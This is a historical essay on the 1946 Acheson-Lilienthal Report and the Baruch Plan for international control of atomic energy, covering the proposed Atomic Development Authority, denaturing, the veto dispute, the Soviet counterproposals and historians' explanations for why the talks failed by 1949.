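The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments altogether. If no country could legally own a uranium mine or a plutonium reactor, countries would have much less to compete over. Any unauthorised mine, reactor or enrichment plant would also be a "red light", the consultants' term for something that was a warning in itself, whatever its purpose. So would any interference with the ADA's own plants. A government might be able to hide one unauthorised facility, but a secret programme large enough to matter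 would need a whole chain of them, which the consultants thought impossible to hide.

Barnard and colleagues wanted the Atomic Development Authority to develop atomic energy as well as guard it. Its staff would then know the latest technology from their own work, and the prospect of building a new industry would attract better people. They compared this to air transport, whose growth had helped airlines recruit able young staff.

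These were predictions, because nobody had tried either system. The pessimism about recruiting inspectors has proved the least accurate. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has found people to monitor national facilities, which it does not own. The warning about leaving dangerous plants under national control has proved more accurate. Summerscales lists France, India and Pakistan as countries that received help with civilian atomic energy and went on to build weapons.

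### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants did not want the ADA to run everything. They thought a complete monopoly would be hard to live under and would bring back some of the resentment and deceit they associated with inspection. It would also cut the ADA off from outside experts, whose work could keep it from becoming inbred and bureaucratic.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore divided atomic work into dangerous and safe activities. It defined an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after small alterations. Those problems were obtaining raw material, producing enough good fissile material, and turning that material into a weapon. An activity was safe if, with light supervision, it could not physically contribute to a bomb, whatever its operators intended.

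The distinction relied heavily on denaturing, which means adding another isotope of the same element to reactor fuel so that the fuel still works in a reactor but not in a bomb.

| Activity | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Provides raw material |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | Makes bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Dangerous | Makes bomb material |
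| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Turns material into weapons |
| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and technology | Safe | No reason to limit it on security grounds |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Safe | Too little material, and of the wrong quality |
| Running large power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe, but marginal | Diversion would be slow and conspicuous |

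The consultants had doubts about the power reactors. To make weapons from the fuel, a government would have to shut down the reactor, remove the radioactive waste products and the denaturant from the fuel, and build a weapons plant. The consultants estimated that this might take two or three years and yield a small number of bombs. They accepted the risk because these reactors would open much of the power industry to countries and companies. However, the reactors would depend on dangerous plants to make their fuel, and those plants would generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from a safe reactor.

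The line between dangerous and safe activities would move as the technology changed, so the ADA would have to keep reviewing it. The consultants did not settle who would approve a change. They suggested that some decisions might need the consent of individual countries, that others could go to a body such as the Security Council, and that the ADA could make the rest itself. They also left open how the ADA would take back an activity it had already allowed, which could be very difficult if a country had come to depend on the electricity.

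### What the ADA would own, run and license

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority (ADA), whose first job would be to gain control of the world's uranium and thorium. The ADA would own or lease the deposits, do all the mining and refining, and hold the stockpiles. Its geologists would survey the world continuously for new deposits and would need the right to return to any region as knowledge improved. The report expressed the hope that the surveys would rule out most places, so that the geologists would need less access over time.

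The ADA would also take over the work of Oak Ridge and Hanford and build more plants like them. The existing reactors ran too cool to generate electricity, so one of the ADA's early research tasks would be to design reactors that could.

The international authority would also do research on atomic explosives. The consultants argued that the field was in its infancy, and that the authority could not tell which materials and activities were dangerous unless it knew what kinds of bomb were possible. They did not want to leave this research to rival governments, and they thought a ban on it would be hard to enforce and dangerous in itself.

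The ADA would regulate safe activities. A country that wanted a research reactor, for example, would submit its design for approval and advice, receive a licence, and lease denatured fuel from the ADA. The ADA would deal with governments rather than directly with companies or universities. Its engineers would visit the licensed reactors, partly to give technical help, and the consultants thought these engineers would learn more this way than ordinary inspectors would.

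The ADA would have access to mines and licensed reactors, but a government would put any secret work elsewhere. The consultants suggested that in such cases the ADA take its evidence to a body such as the International Court. If the court found the evidence adequate, it could ask the country to admit the ADA's staff. The consultants admitted that this idea raised many questions, one of which is what would happen if the country refused. Summerscales describes the report as relying on openness and cooperation for enforcement instead of immediate punishment. Baruch later added penalties.

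### From the mine to a national power station

The richest uranium ore of the period came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. It was typically about 65% uranium, so a tonne held around 650 kilograms, about a thirteenth of the natural uranium that went into one uranium bomb.

| Step | Who owns and runs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Miners dig up the ore | The ADA owns or leases the deposit and runs the mine | ADA geologists, who also look for unauthorised mines |
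| A refinery turns the ore into uranium metal or a salt | The ADA, which sells by-products such as radium commercially | ADA auditors |
| The uranium goes into a stockpile | The ADA, which limits how much builds up in any one country | ADA auditors |
| A reactor turns some of the uranium into plutonium, and a chemical plant extracts it | The ADA, which passes the surplus heat or electricity to the host country | ADA staff, with perhaps a small United Nations guard |
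| A plant denatures the plutonium | The ADA | ADA staff |
| A government applies for fuel | The ADA keeps ownership and leases the fuel | ADA engineers, who review the reactor's design and perhaps inspect its construction |
| A national power station uses the fuel | The country or a company runs the reactor, but the ADA still owns the fuel | ADA engineers, who visit often under the terms of the lease |

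At the rate of the wartime Hanford reactors, 650 kilograms of uranium would yield only about 160 grams of plutonium, so the Atomic Development Authority (ADA) would have to combine this with plutonium from many more tonnes of uranium.

The design of the power station would provide another check. It would have no place to insert uranium or thorium, because neutrons from the fuel could turn either into new bomb material. The builders might have to use iron or lead for the structure and make it impossible to remove. The operators would also have to go back to the ADA for more fuel when the reactor used up its supply. This would give the ADA a way to put pressure on a country that broke its licence, though the consultants did not list it as a penalty.

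The ADA would be owner, operator and auditor until the fuel reached the power station. The consultants saw this as an advantage because the ADA could choose mines and processes that were easy to audit. But other governments would then have to trust the ADA's accounts or find some way to check them.

### Spreading the plants among countries

In 1946 all the major atomic plants were in the United States. The consultants recognised that other countries had no protection against an American atomic attack except America's peaceful intentions or a secret programme of their own. Transferring the plants to an international owner would change little if they all stayed there, since the United States could take them back.

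*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the Atomic Development Authority (ADA) build similar plants and stockpiles in different countries until no country had a large advantage. The report conceded that the ADA could not defend a plant against the country around it, and that any United Nations guard would be little more than a token. Plants elsewhere would provide the protection, because if one government seized those on its territory, other governments could take over the ones on theirs and would not be at a disadvantage. The ADA would also keep stocks of bomb material as small as it economically could.

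The consultants suggested writing the plan for locating the plants into the ADA's charter. The dangerous plants would go to countries chosen on strategic grounds. Each host country could then choose a site to suit its economy, and would decide how to use the power. Safe power reactors could go to whichever countries offered the most for them, which would favour those with little coal, oil or water power.

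The balance was risky for the United States because the ADA would have to build plutonium or enrichment plants in other countries, presumably including the Soviet Union. If the scheme then collapsed, the Soviet government would have a working plant that it might otherwise have taken years to build. The consultants accepted this risk because they thought the American monopoly would end anyway. Anyone who expected it to last twenty years, as Groves did, would see the United States as giving up much more. The balance also did little directly for countries with no plants, which would still depend on the major powers to restrain one another.

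### Handing over information, mines, plants and bombs

The United States would give up its advantages in stages. The covering letter from Acheson's committee described at least four points at which it would have to release information:

1. During the United Nations talks, it would release enough for the other delegates to judge whether the plan could work.
2. Once governments had set up the ADA, it would release most of the remaining science, but neither the industrial know-how nor the design of the bomb.
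3. When the ADA was ready to run production plants, it would provide the know-how for them.
4. When the ADA took up research on explosives, it would explain how to build a bomb.

The initial disclosure would have been modest. In December 1945 a committee of seven scientists had sorted the Manhattan Project's secrets into those the government should publish at once, those it should publish eventually, and those it should keep unless effective international control existed. The consultants concluded that the talks would require nothing from the last group. Much of what the delegates needed was already public or recommended for immediate release, and the rest was about a third of the items recommended for eventual release. They also warned against withholding too much later, because the Atomic Development Authority (ADA) might never start work without technical information.

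Physical things would follow a similar order, with raw materials first, then production plants, then explosives. The consultants fixed only the first step, because they held that the ADA had to control uranium before it could do anything else safely. They thought governments could negotiate the rest of the schedule, and that its order would affect whether countries accepted the plan but not whether it worked.

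The plan left the most contentious decisions open. Once it was in full operation, no country would legally own atomic weapons, but the consultants did not specify whether the United States would dismantle its bombs or hand them to the ADA, or when. The covering letter stated explicitly that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan or when the ADA began work. The United States would have to stop at some stage, and its government would choose when. Stimson, by contrast, had wanted to offer a halt in production at the start.

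The consultants reassured American readers that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down during the transition, because its plants would still be on its own soil. This was a good argument for Congress, but it gave other countries reason to worry. They would have to open their territory to surveyors and give up their mines while the United States went on making bombs, with no date by which it had to stop.

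### Denaturing

Denaturing came under criticism almost immediately. The consultants had written that denatured material was unusable in bombs by any method then known, unless someone removed the denaturant. For security reasons they could not publish the technical details, and some readers took the claim to mean that denaturing solved the problem. Groves convened leading project scientists to clarify the claim. Twelve of them, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, signed the explanation in the Department of State's 9 April press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

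The scientists explained that the denaturant is chemically the same as the material around it, so removing it takes a plant of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. Building one and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or only some months if the plant already existed. They added that in some cases denaturing would not prevent an explosion but would only make the bomb much less effective. They still expected it to help, but only as part of a wider system of control.

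Later experts were more pessimistic about plutonium. The National Academy of Sciences found in *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can make a nuclear weapon, although some are less convenient and efficient. Jones (2018) wrote *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* to debunk what its foreword calls a long-standing myth that plutonium from power reactors is useless for weapons. DeVolpi disagrees, arguing that plutonium that has spent a long time in a reactor is, for practical purposes, demilitarised. But DeVolpi is writing about weapons of military quality, and the ADA would also have had to worry about a government willing to use a cruder bomb.

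Denaturing works better for uranium, because uranium-235 heavily diluted with uranium-238 cannot explode until someone enriches it again. But uranium-238 turns into plutonium inside a reactor, so a power station using this fuel would slowly make new bomb material. Course slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) review the activities the report classed as safe and relabel power plants "not so safe."

This weakens the plan but does not make it unworkable. The consultants had said that the line between safe and dangerous activities might move, and the Atomic Development Authority could have reclassified power reactors as dangerous. But it would then have had to run almost the whole atomic power industry, which was the kind of monopoly the consultants had wanted to avoid.

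### Warning time

The consultants estimated that a government that seized ADA plants would need a year or more to make enough bombs to have an important influence on a war. The estimate was reasonable in 1946, when the United States, with all its plants and experience, built only seven bombs. But it built 123 in 1949. As designs and production methods improved, a government that seized the same plants could have made bombs faster, so other countries would have had less warning.

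The estimate also depended on what the government had done before it seized anything. It could secretly design a bomb or build a plant to remove the denaturant. The openness that the consultants wanted would have made such preparation easier, since they expected no secrets about atomic energy to remain once the plan was fully working. The United States would have needed the least preparation, because it already had people who had built bombs. The ADA could spread plants evenly among countries much faster than it could spread this experience.

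Other countries would probably have used the warning to seize their own plants and start making bombs, unless they were willing to go to war at once. A breakdown would then have led to an arms race in which the main powers started at about the same point. This would still have been better protection against a surprise attack than they had in 1946.

### Finding the uranium

The plan relied on uranium being hard to find. The consultants believed that rich deposits occurred only under special geological conditions, so the ADA would have to watch only a fairly small part of the world. They hoped that control of the ore would make other large-scale inspection unnecessary. According to Summerscales, prospectors had found by the 1950s that uranium was more abundant than people had thought, so controlling the mines was no longer workable.

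Even after this discovery, an unauthorised mine would still have been a clear violation of the legal rule. But the ADA would have had to search far more territory, and so would have needed more of the intrusive inspection that the plan was supposed to avoid.

### Would the staff stay loyal?

The consultants worried that inspectors would lose morale and loyalty as they met with hostility. They were more confident about the ADA's staff, whom it would recruit from many countries, because the work would be interesting and useful. Such work would probably attract good engineers, but they might still pass on information or falsify accounts if their own governments asked them to. This risk was already apparent in early 1946, when the public learned that a spy ring in Canada had passed atomic information to the Soviet Union.

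The plan limited some of the damage that disloyal staff could do. Spying would matter less as the ADA published more of what it knew, and the balance of plants did not depend on the staff resisting a seizure. Staff who falsified the accounts were a greater danger. A plutonium bomb needed only about six kilograms of the metal, so a few people in the right jobs might be able to hide the loss of enough for a weapon. The consultants suggested that the ADA could consider political conditions when it chose its sites and staff, but they did not explain how it would vet people or handle divided loyalties.

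The plan also relied on governments wanting what the Atomic Development Authority offered. Oppenheimer later doubted that they had wanted it enough. In 1948 he wrote that the benefits of atomic energy were mostly long-term, and that nobody could honestly present them as urgent to countries that were short of food, fuel and housing after the war.

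## Why did the atomic negotiations of 1946 fail?

In June 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and each wanted the other to take the first serious risk. The Americans wanted the Soviet Union to open its territory and accept international control before the United States gave up its bombs. The Soviet delegation wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before a control system was set up. The delegates also argued for months about the veto in the Security Council, but the talks would probably have failed even without that quarrel. Historians still disagree about whether either government wanted an agreement.

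### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the American plan. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman trusted him to defend American interests. On 14 June Baruch proposed an Atomic Development Authority (ADA) that would run all the dangerous work and license the rest, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal report had recommended. His most important addition to the report's plan was punishment for violations.

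The consultants had said little about what would happen to a government that broke the agreement. In his speech to the UNAEC, Baruch said that earlier attempts simply to renounce a weapon had failed, and that people wanted "an international law with teeth in it". He listed five offences for which the treaty should fix penalties in advance:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb
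- seizing a plant that the ADA owned or licensed
- wilfully interfering with the ADA's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one

Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) agreed, so any of them could veto a penalty against itself. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for atomic violations and keep it for everything else. His practical reason was that he thought the Council would have too little time to debate a response. Once the ADA had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

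Baruch also gave private industry a larger role. The consultants had wanted the ADA to own or lease every uranium deposit and do all the mining itself. Baruch spoke of bringing uranium and thorium under the ADA's "dominion", and said that the form of control would depend on the geology and economics of each deposit. He wanted to interfere with existing companies and state enterprises no more than control required. Mining companies would have found this easier to accept, but it blurred the consultants' simple rule that any mine not run by the ADA was a violation.

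He kept the worldwide survey of raw materials and insisted that it come early. In his view, nobody could make fair plans for mining and distributing uranium until every country knew where the uranium was. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to admit foreign geologists near the start of the process.

The consultants had not said when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch set conditions but gave no date. The United States would stop production, dispose of its existing bombs and give the ADA full technical information only after governments had agreed on a control system, put it into effective operation and set up the punishments. He also suggested that before a country gave up a winning weapon, it needed a guarantee against germ warfare, gas and perhaps war itself.

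Truman told a press conference on 20 June that he endorsed everything in Bernard Baruch's plan, including the provisions on the veto, according to the Truman Library's transcript. Some of his diplomats had reservations. A week later, James Doyle, a State Department official, advised Acheson that the talks should stick to the functions of an international authority and that it would be unwise to take up enforcement at that point (Doyle 1946, *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*).

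### Gromyko's counterproposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty that banned the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries that joined would destroy their bombs within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violators severely. A second proposal dealt with the control of peaceful atomic energy. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, from Papers Past, reports that Gromyko also argued that the technology would inevitably spread to many countries, so governments should organise the exchange of information properly.

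Only the United States had any bombs to destroy under the ban Gromyko proposed. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist who advised the French delegation, points out in *A forerunner of the NPT* (1986) that each government would have enforced the ban on itself through its own laws, which he calls the opposite of international inspection. In his view, Gromyko was asking the United States to disarm unilaterally, with nothing in return and no way to check that others were complying.

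In late July, Gromyko clarified that national sovereignty meant each country would punish violators within its own borders, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*. A few days later, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, he added that the Security Council could also impose sanctions. In the same statement, he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. But he wanted to keep the veto, so the Soviet Union or the United States could have blocked any Council sanctions against itself.

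| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A treaty creates the ADA, which surveys uranium and thorium and takes control of them | A treaty bans the production and use of atomic weapons |
| When the bombs go | After the control system is working, with no fixed date | Within three months |
| Inspection | The ADA inspects licensed work and has access to look for secret activities | None in the ban itself, with control left for later talks |
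| Ownership | The ADA owns or manages dangerous plants and owns the material they make | Governments keep their mines and plants |
| Veto | No veto over punishment for atomic violations | The veto stays |
| Punishment | The treaty fixes penalties in advance | National laws, and sanctions if the Security Council agrees |

### What each side could lose halfway

If both countries had adopted Baruch's plan and the United States had stopped cooperating partway through, the Soviet Union would by then have let in foreign surveyors, revealed its uranium deposits and probably given up its own bomb programme. The United States would still have had its bombs and plants, and it would have known much more about where Soviet targets were. The Soviet Union could have expelled the surveyors, but it could not have made those locations secret again.

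If the negotiators had adopted Gromyko's plan and the Soviet Union had then refused any system of control once the bombs were gone, the United States would have given up the weapon it was counting on to offset the Soviet army in Europe. It would also have had no way to tell whether Soviet scientists were still working on a bomb. This loss would have been serious but easier to reverse, because Gromyko's ban covered weapons and did not require the United States to dismantle Oak Ridge or Hanford. At their 1946 rate of production, the Americans could probably have rebuilt their small stockpile in little more than a year. Those months without bombs would have been dangerous if a crisis had come, and an American president would have had to break the treaty openly to rebuild.

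Each government proposed a plan under which it would have lost little if the other side broke the agreement. If the Soviet Union had abandoned Baruch's plan early, the Americans would have lost some scientific information and kept their bombs. If the United States had broken Gromyko's ban, the Soviet Union would have been roughly where it started, with its territory closed and its programme intact.

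### Wallace's two cards

Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, was the best-known American critic of Baruch's stages. He had supported Stimson in the cabinet the year before. On 23 July 1946 he sent Truman a long letter on relations with the Soviet Union, in which he compared the talks to a card game. The Soviet Union held only two cards, which were that the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. Wallace thought these were weak beside the American stockpile of bombs, working factories and worldwide network of air bases. Yet the United States was asking the Soviet Union to show both cards at once, and would then decide whether to go on playing. He thought that Americans in the same position would have made a counterproposal for the record and put their real effort into building a bomb.

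Wallace (1946), in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, also asked how American behaviour looked from abroad. The United States was spending $13 billion on its armed forces, still making bombs, building long-range bombers and seeking air bases across half the globe. It had also tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 July, seventeen days after Baruch's speech. Wallace wanted a treaty with a definite sequence of steps, which he called the most important question in the talks. He thought the veto dispute was irrelevant and that Baruch should never have raised it.

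The letter became public in September, during a wider row over Wallace's foreign policy views, and Truman dismissed him on 20 September. Baruch and Wallace met to discuss the letter's account of the American plan but did not agree. According to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* (1946), Baruch then told reporters that Wallace's account was either "misinformation or complete distortion". Wallace answered that Baruch's inflexibility had created the impasse.

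Baruch had a fair point about one part of Wallace's letter. He had told the UNAEC that the ADA's charter should either fix the stages or set out how to move from one to the next, so the United States would not have decided each step alone. But the United States could have stayed out of the treaty until the charter suited it, and Baruch had also made American disarmament depend on "an adequate system of control becoming fully effective". The delegates would have had to agree on what was adequate, and a government that wanted to keep its bombs could have disputed that for years. Wallace's main complaint, that the Soviet Union would have to reveal its secrets long before the Americans disarmed, was correct, and Goldschmidt read the American plan the same way.

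The United States replied that if it disarmed first, nothing would be left to enforce the deal. OSTI's *International Control*, a history by the US Department of Energy, explains that the United States, with its army shrinking, would not give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. If it had destroyed its bombs and then caught the Soviet Union cheating, it could have protested, or gone to war with a much smaller army. Experts from Canada, China, France and Britain later argued more broadly in the UNAEC that no country could realistically renounce atomic weapons without any assurance that others would be unable to make them.

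This is a good objection to Gromyko's three-month deadline but a weaker defence of Baruch's plan, because the United States could have offered a compromise in which it stopped making bombs at the start and kept the few it had until inspection began. Stimson had suggested something similar in September 1945.

### Did the veto matter?

Acheson thought that Baruch had led the American delegation into a dead end. In November 1946 he spent three hours explaining why to John Ross, an adviser to the delegation at the General Assembly. According to *Memorandum of Conversation, by Mr. John C. Ross*, Acheson called the talk of enforcement "paper talk" and said the world had no marshal or sheriff who could automatically enforce a treaty. He said the problem was the Soviet Union, not small countries. If the Soviet Union broke the agreement, the world would split into two blocs and there would be war,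 whatever the Security Council's rules were.

The newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann made a similar argument in public. He said that neither a veto nor a majority vote could determine whether governments would fight a great power that broke the treaty, because that depended on whether they were willing. If this is right, Baruch and the Soviet Union were arguing over a veto that had little practical value.

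The clause might still have helped. A treaty that named the offences and ruled out a veto would have given other governments legal cover to act quickly and made it harder for them to claim they were unsure what had happened. But it would not have enabled them to defeat the Soviet army. Acheson's argument also makes the order of disarmament more important, because if enforcement ultimately meant war, each side had to care a great deal about which weapons it would still have when the agreement broke down.

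The veto was politically very important to Moscow, which had made it a major condition for joining the United Nations in 1945. The Soviet Union expected to be outvoted on almost everything, since its only ally in the UNAEC was Poland. *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission*, an American law review article from 1948, describes the veto as a comfort to the Soviet Union against a usually hostile majority. Baruch was therefore asking the Soviet Union to give up something it valued highly, even though his own government's chief expert on the subject thought this would achieve almost nothing.

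Some of Baruch's staff also wanted a way out of the argument over sanctions and the veto. Acheson told Ross that Herbert Swope, one of Baruch's closest advisers, was sick of it. Others hoped to use Article 51 of the Charter, which recognises a country's right to defend itself. They wanted to treat a serious atomic violation like an attack, so that countries could respond without waiting for the Security Council. A mild version of this idea appeared in the UNAEC's final report, but Baruch also kept the ban on the veto.

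### From June to the vote of 30 December

The UNAEC consisted of the eleven countries on the Security Council and Canada. In a closed meeting on 24 July, Gromyko declared the American plan unacceptable. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) stresses that the proposed authority would have decided by majority vote, and that the United States could count on a majority.

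The scientists on the UNAEC's technical committee examined whether control was feasible, leaving aside the question of who should do it. By October they had agreed that control was feasible, including those from the Soviet Union. This gave the delegates some common ground but did not help them decide on stages or the veto.

In the General Assembly on 29 October, Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. He warned that one side might answer the other's atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else". But the day before, Stalin had told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November the Soviet delegation added inspection to its disarmament proposals, and on 14 December a committee of the General Assembly unanimously passed a resolution on reducing armaments that used much of Molotov's wording.

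By then Baruch wanted a vote that would force the Soviet Union to take a clear position. When he raised the idea with Acheson in late October, Acheson doubted that Baruch had the ten votes he was counting on, and had definite information that the British disagreed with Baruch. Acheson preferred to spend another one to three months studying what different kinds of control would mean at each stage from the mine to the finished fuel. He and his colleagues eventually decided to let Baruch have his vote, provided it took stock of progress instead of declaring a final break. They also agreed that they needed to draw attention to Soviet intransigence. By November, winning the public argument had become one of the aims of American policy.

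Baruch introduced a resolution on 5 December. Gromyko stopped taking part in the discussion on 17 December, saying he needed more time to study it. Three days later the UNAEC approved the American plan in principle after Canada proposed a compromise, under which a working committee would rewrite the plan to match the General Assembly's resolution. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946) reports that ten members voted in favour and Poland abstained.

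The final vote came on 30 December. According to a cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946), Gromyko's main objections were that the report did not place atomic control firmly under the Security Council, that its section on the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should have come first. Gromyko asked the UNAEC to set the report aside and go through Baruch's resolution item by item. The Australians complained that this would throw away six months of work.

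Gromyko did make one useful concession. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) quotes him agreeing that control and inspection bodies could decide by majority vote in appropriate cases. The Soviet Union was therefore no longer asking for a veto over daily inspection, only over punishment. Kihss, who covered the meeting for the *New York Herald Tribune*, was too optimistic in calling the veto over punishment the only major disagreement left, because Gromyko had just repeated that the bombs must be eliminated first.

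The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto, then dropped the idea. Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, Egypt, France, Mexico, the Netherlands and the United States voted for the report. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

The Australian cable and a US government chronology in the ICAAD archive both place this vote in the UNAEC on 30 December. Some accounts place it in the Security Council, and others date it to 31 December, the day the report was due at the Council. The venue matters because the Soviet Union had no veto in the UNAEC, where members were only adopting recommendations. Gromyko could let the report through there and still block it in the Council.

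Baruch resigned within days of the vote. Truman, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the result a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. The vote was a diplomatic success, but the Soviet Union, the one country whose agreement the United States needed, had not agreed. The UNAEC's diplomats and scientists did not know that Soviet scientists had started their first reactor less than a week before the vote.

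### The deadlock, 1947 to 1949

The talks went on for almost three more years. On 5 March 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that countries must destroy their bombs and stop making them before they signed any treaty on control. Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* called the speech his most violent attack yet on the American plan. He argued that an international owner would have unlimited power to interfere in a country's internal affairs. Oppenheimer, the main designer of the ADA, was by then convinced that the Soviet Union would never lift its secrecy, and he advised breaking off the talks.

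The Security Council instead asked the UNAEC to draft a treaty. From March to September, Western diplomats and scientists worked out the American plan in detail while the Soviet and Polish delegates looked on critically. The Western group spent many sessions on whether the international agency should own uranium still in the ground, and decided it should not. According to Goldschmidt, the Americans never considered putting the plan into effect without the Soviet Union, and knew the work was unrealistic.

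On 11 June 1947 the Soviet Union made its most serious offer, an International Control Commission with its own international staff, who would periodically inspect mines and atomic plants. The inspectors could weigh and analyse materials, check accounts and stocks, demand explanations from governments and carry out special investigations if they suspected a violation. They could not stay in a plant continuously, which the Soviet delegate said would amount to managing it. Governments would keep ownership of everything, and the commission could only recommend punishments to the Security Council, where the veto still applied.

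Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues in Paris the next day that the chance of an agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. He thought the Soviet offer would have had a great influence a year earlier. But it kept the old condition that the ban on atomic weapons had to be in force before countries could conclude the treaty on inspection.

The majority never treated the offer as a basis for negotiation and rejected it on 5 April 1948 by nine votes to two. Goldschmidt helped write the statement behind the rejection, in which he and three other experts argued that the Soviet scheme could not stop governments from diverting material, could not reliably find secret plants, and had no prompt means of enforcement. Years later he pointed out that the same arguments would have ruled out the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By early 1986, 127 countries without nuclear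 weapons had joined that treaty and accepted periodic inspection while other countries kept their bombs.

In May 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the UNAEC reported that it had reached an impasse. On 22 June the Security Council voted nine to two for an American resolution on the UNAEC's reports, but the Soviet vote against it counted as a veto (Office of the Historian, 1948). On 4 November the General Assembly approved the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6 and asked a committee of six countries to look for any remaining basis for agreement. Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949. A month later the committee reported that the two sides still differed fundamentally, and the talks stopped in November.

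### Would Stalin have accepted any plan?

Historians who think the talks were hopeless usually point first to Stalin. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, and never slowed it down for the negotiations. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that he would have refused any plan that stopped him from getting a bomb. David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet bomb, reaches much the same conclusion.

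Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) traces how inspection became part of the Soviet position. Holloway had access to cables between Stalin and Molotov, mostly from the last three months of 1946, that Radchenko obtained from a Moscow archive. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the bomb programme, warning that the Soviet Union was conducting a "passive defense" and looked as though it opposed verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. He suggested adding a point on inspection bodies, and Stalin approved it two days later.

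The cables show that Stalin followed the talks closely and was willing to change the Soviet position, but not that he expected or wanted an agreement. In them, Molotov presented inspection as an answer to American criticism. Holloway thinks Stalin's main aim was to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. A reasonable-sounding counterproposal would have served this aim whether or not Stalin meant to carry it out.

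Gromyko gave the most direct testimony, about forty years later. He said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, but added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If Stalin refused partly because of this belief, Gromyko's statement does not settle what Stalin would have done if the Americans had started to disarm. Gromyko was also an old man recalling a leader who rarely explained himself, even to his own diplomats.

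Stalin had good reasons to dislike the Baruch Plan even if he was open to some other agreement. The Soviet Union kept the locations of its factories and bases secret to protect against an American atomic attack, so letting in foreign surveyors would have weakened its defences while the United States still had the bomb. Wallace also reminded Truman that Russia had been invaded many times, and that the United States, Britain, France and Japan had intervened there after the revolution of 1917. According to Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War*, the plan would have ended the Soviet programme and left the United States with a decisive advantage until everyone had worked out the details.

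The Soviet government may not have examined the plan very carefully at first. The 1948 law review article points out that five days after Baruch's speech, Gromyko was ready to discuss the veto but not the proposals for international ownership, even though the Acheson-Lilienthal report had been public since March. This is weak evidence, because Gromyko may have understood the proposals and chosen to begin with the clause he found easiest to attack.

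### Did the United States want an agreement?

Other historians put more of the blame on Washington. Gregg Herken (*The Winning Weapon*), Barton Bernstein and Shane Maddock all emphasise how well the American terms protected the American lead. Maddock sees the plan as the start of a long American effort to keep atomic supremacy. Bernstein holds both governments responsible, concluding that neither was prepared to take the risks the other required.

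There is strong evidence that the United States would not bargain over its main terms. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, quotes Baruch saying that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it", because it had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. The United States kept making bombs during the talks, and Congress passed an act that cut off atomic cooperation even with Britain. Zaidi and Dafoe, who rely heavily on Herken, conclude that the administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control by mid-1946, about when Baruch presented the plan.

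It is harder to show that anyone meant the Soviet Union to reject the plan. Baruch seems to have sincerely believed in punishing violations, and he pressed for it against the advice of people who knew more about the subject. His staff spent the autumn looking for a way around the veto clause, which they would have had little reason to do if it had been intended to make the talks fail. Acheson, who disliked the clause, told Ross that public misunderstanding had trapped Baruch and his people in a cul-de-sac, and did not suggest that they had set out to wreck the talks. The evidence fits a US government that would have accepted an agreement on its own terms, did not expect to get one and saw no need to offer better terms while it was ahead.

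Goldschmidt makes the best case that the offer was genuine, partly because he was a Frenchman who later regretted his own part in the talks. He recalls that the Western experts were completely convinced that atomic energy was too dangerous to leave in national hands. They worked on the details for months and wanted the same rules for their own countries. He also argues that the United States had too few bombs to secretly keep back a significant number. Under the finished scheme, Americans would have given up national control of the world's most advanced atomic industry.

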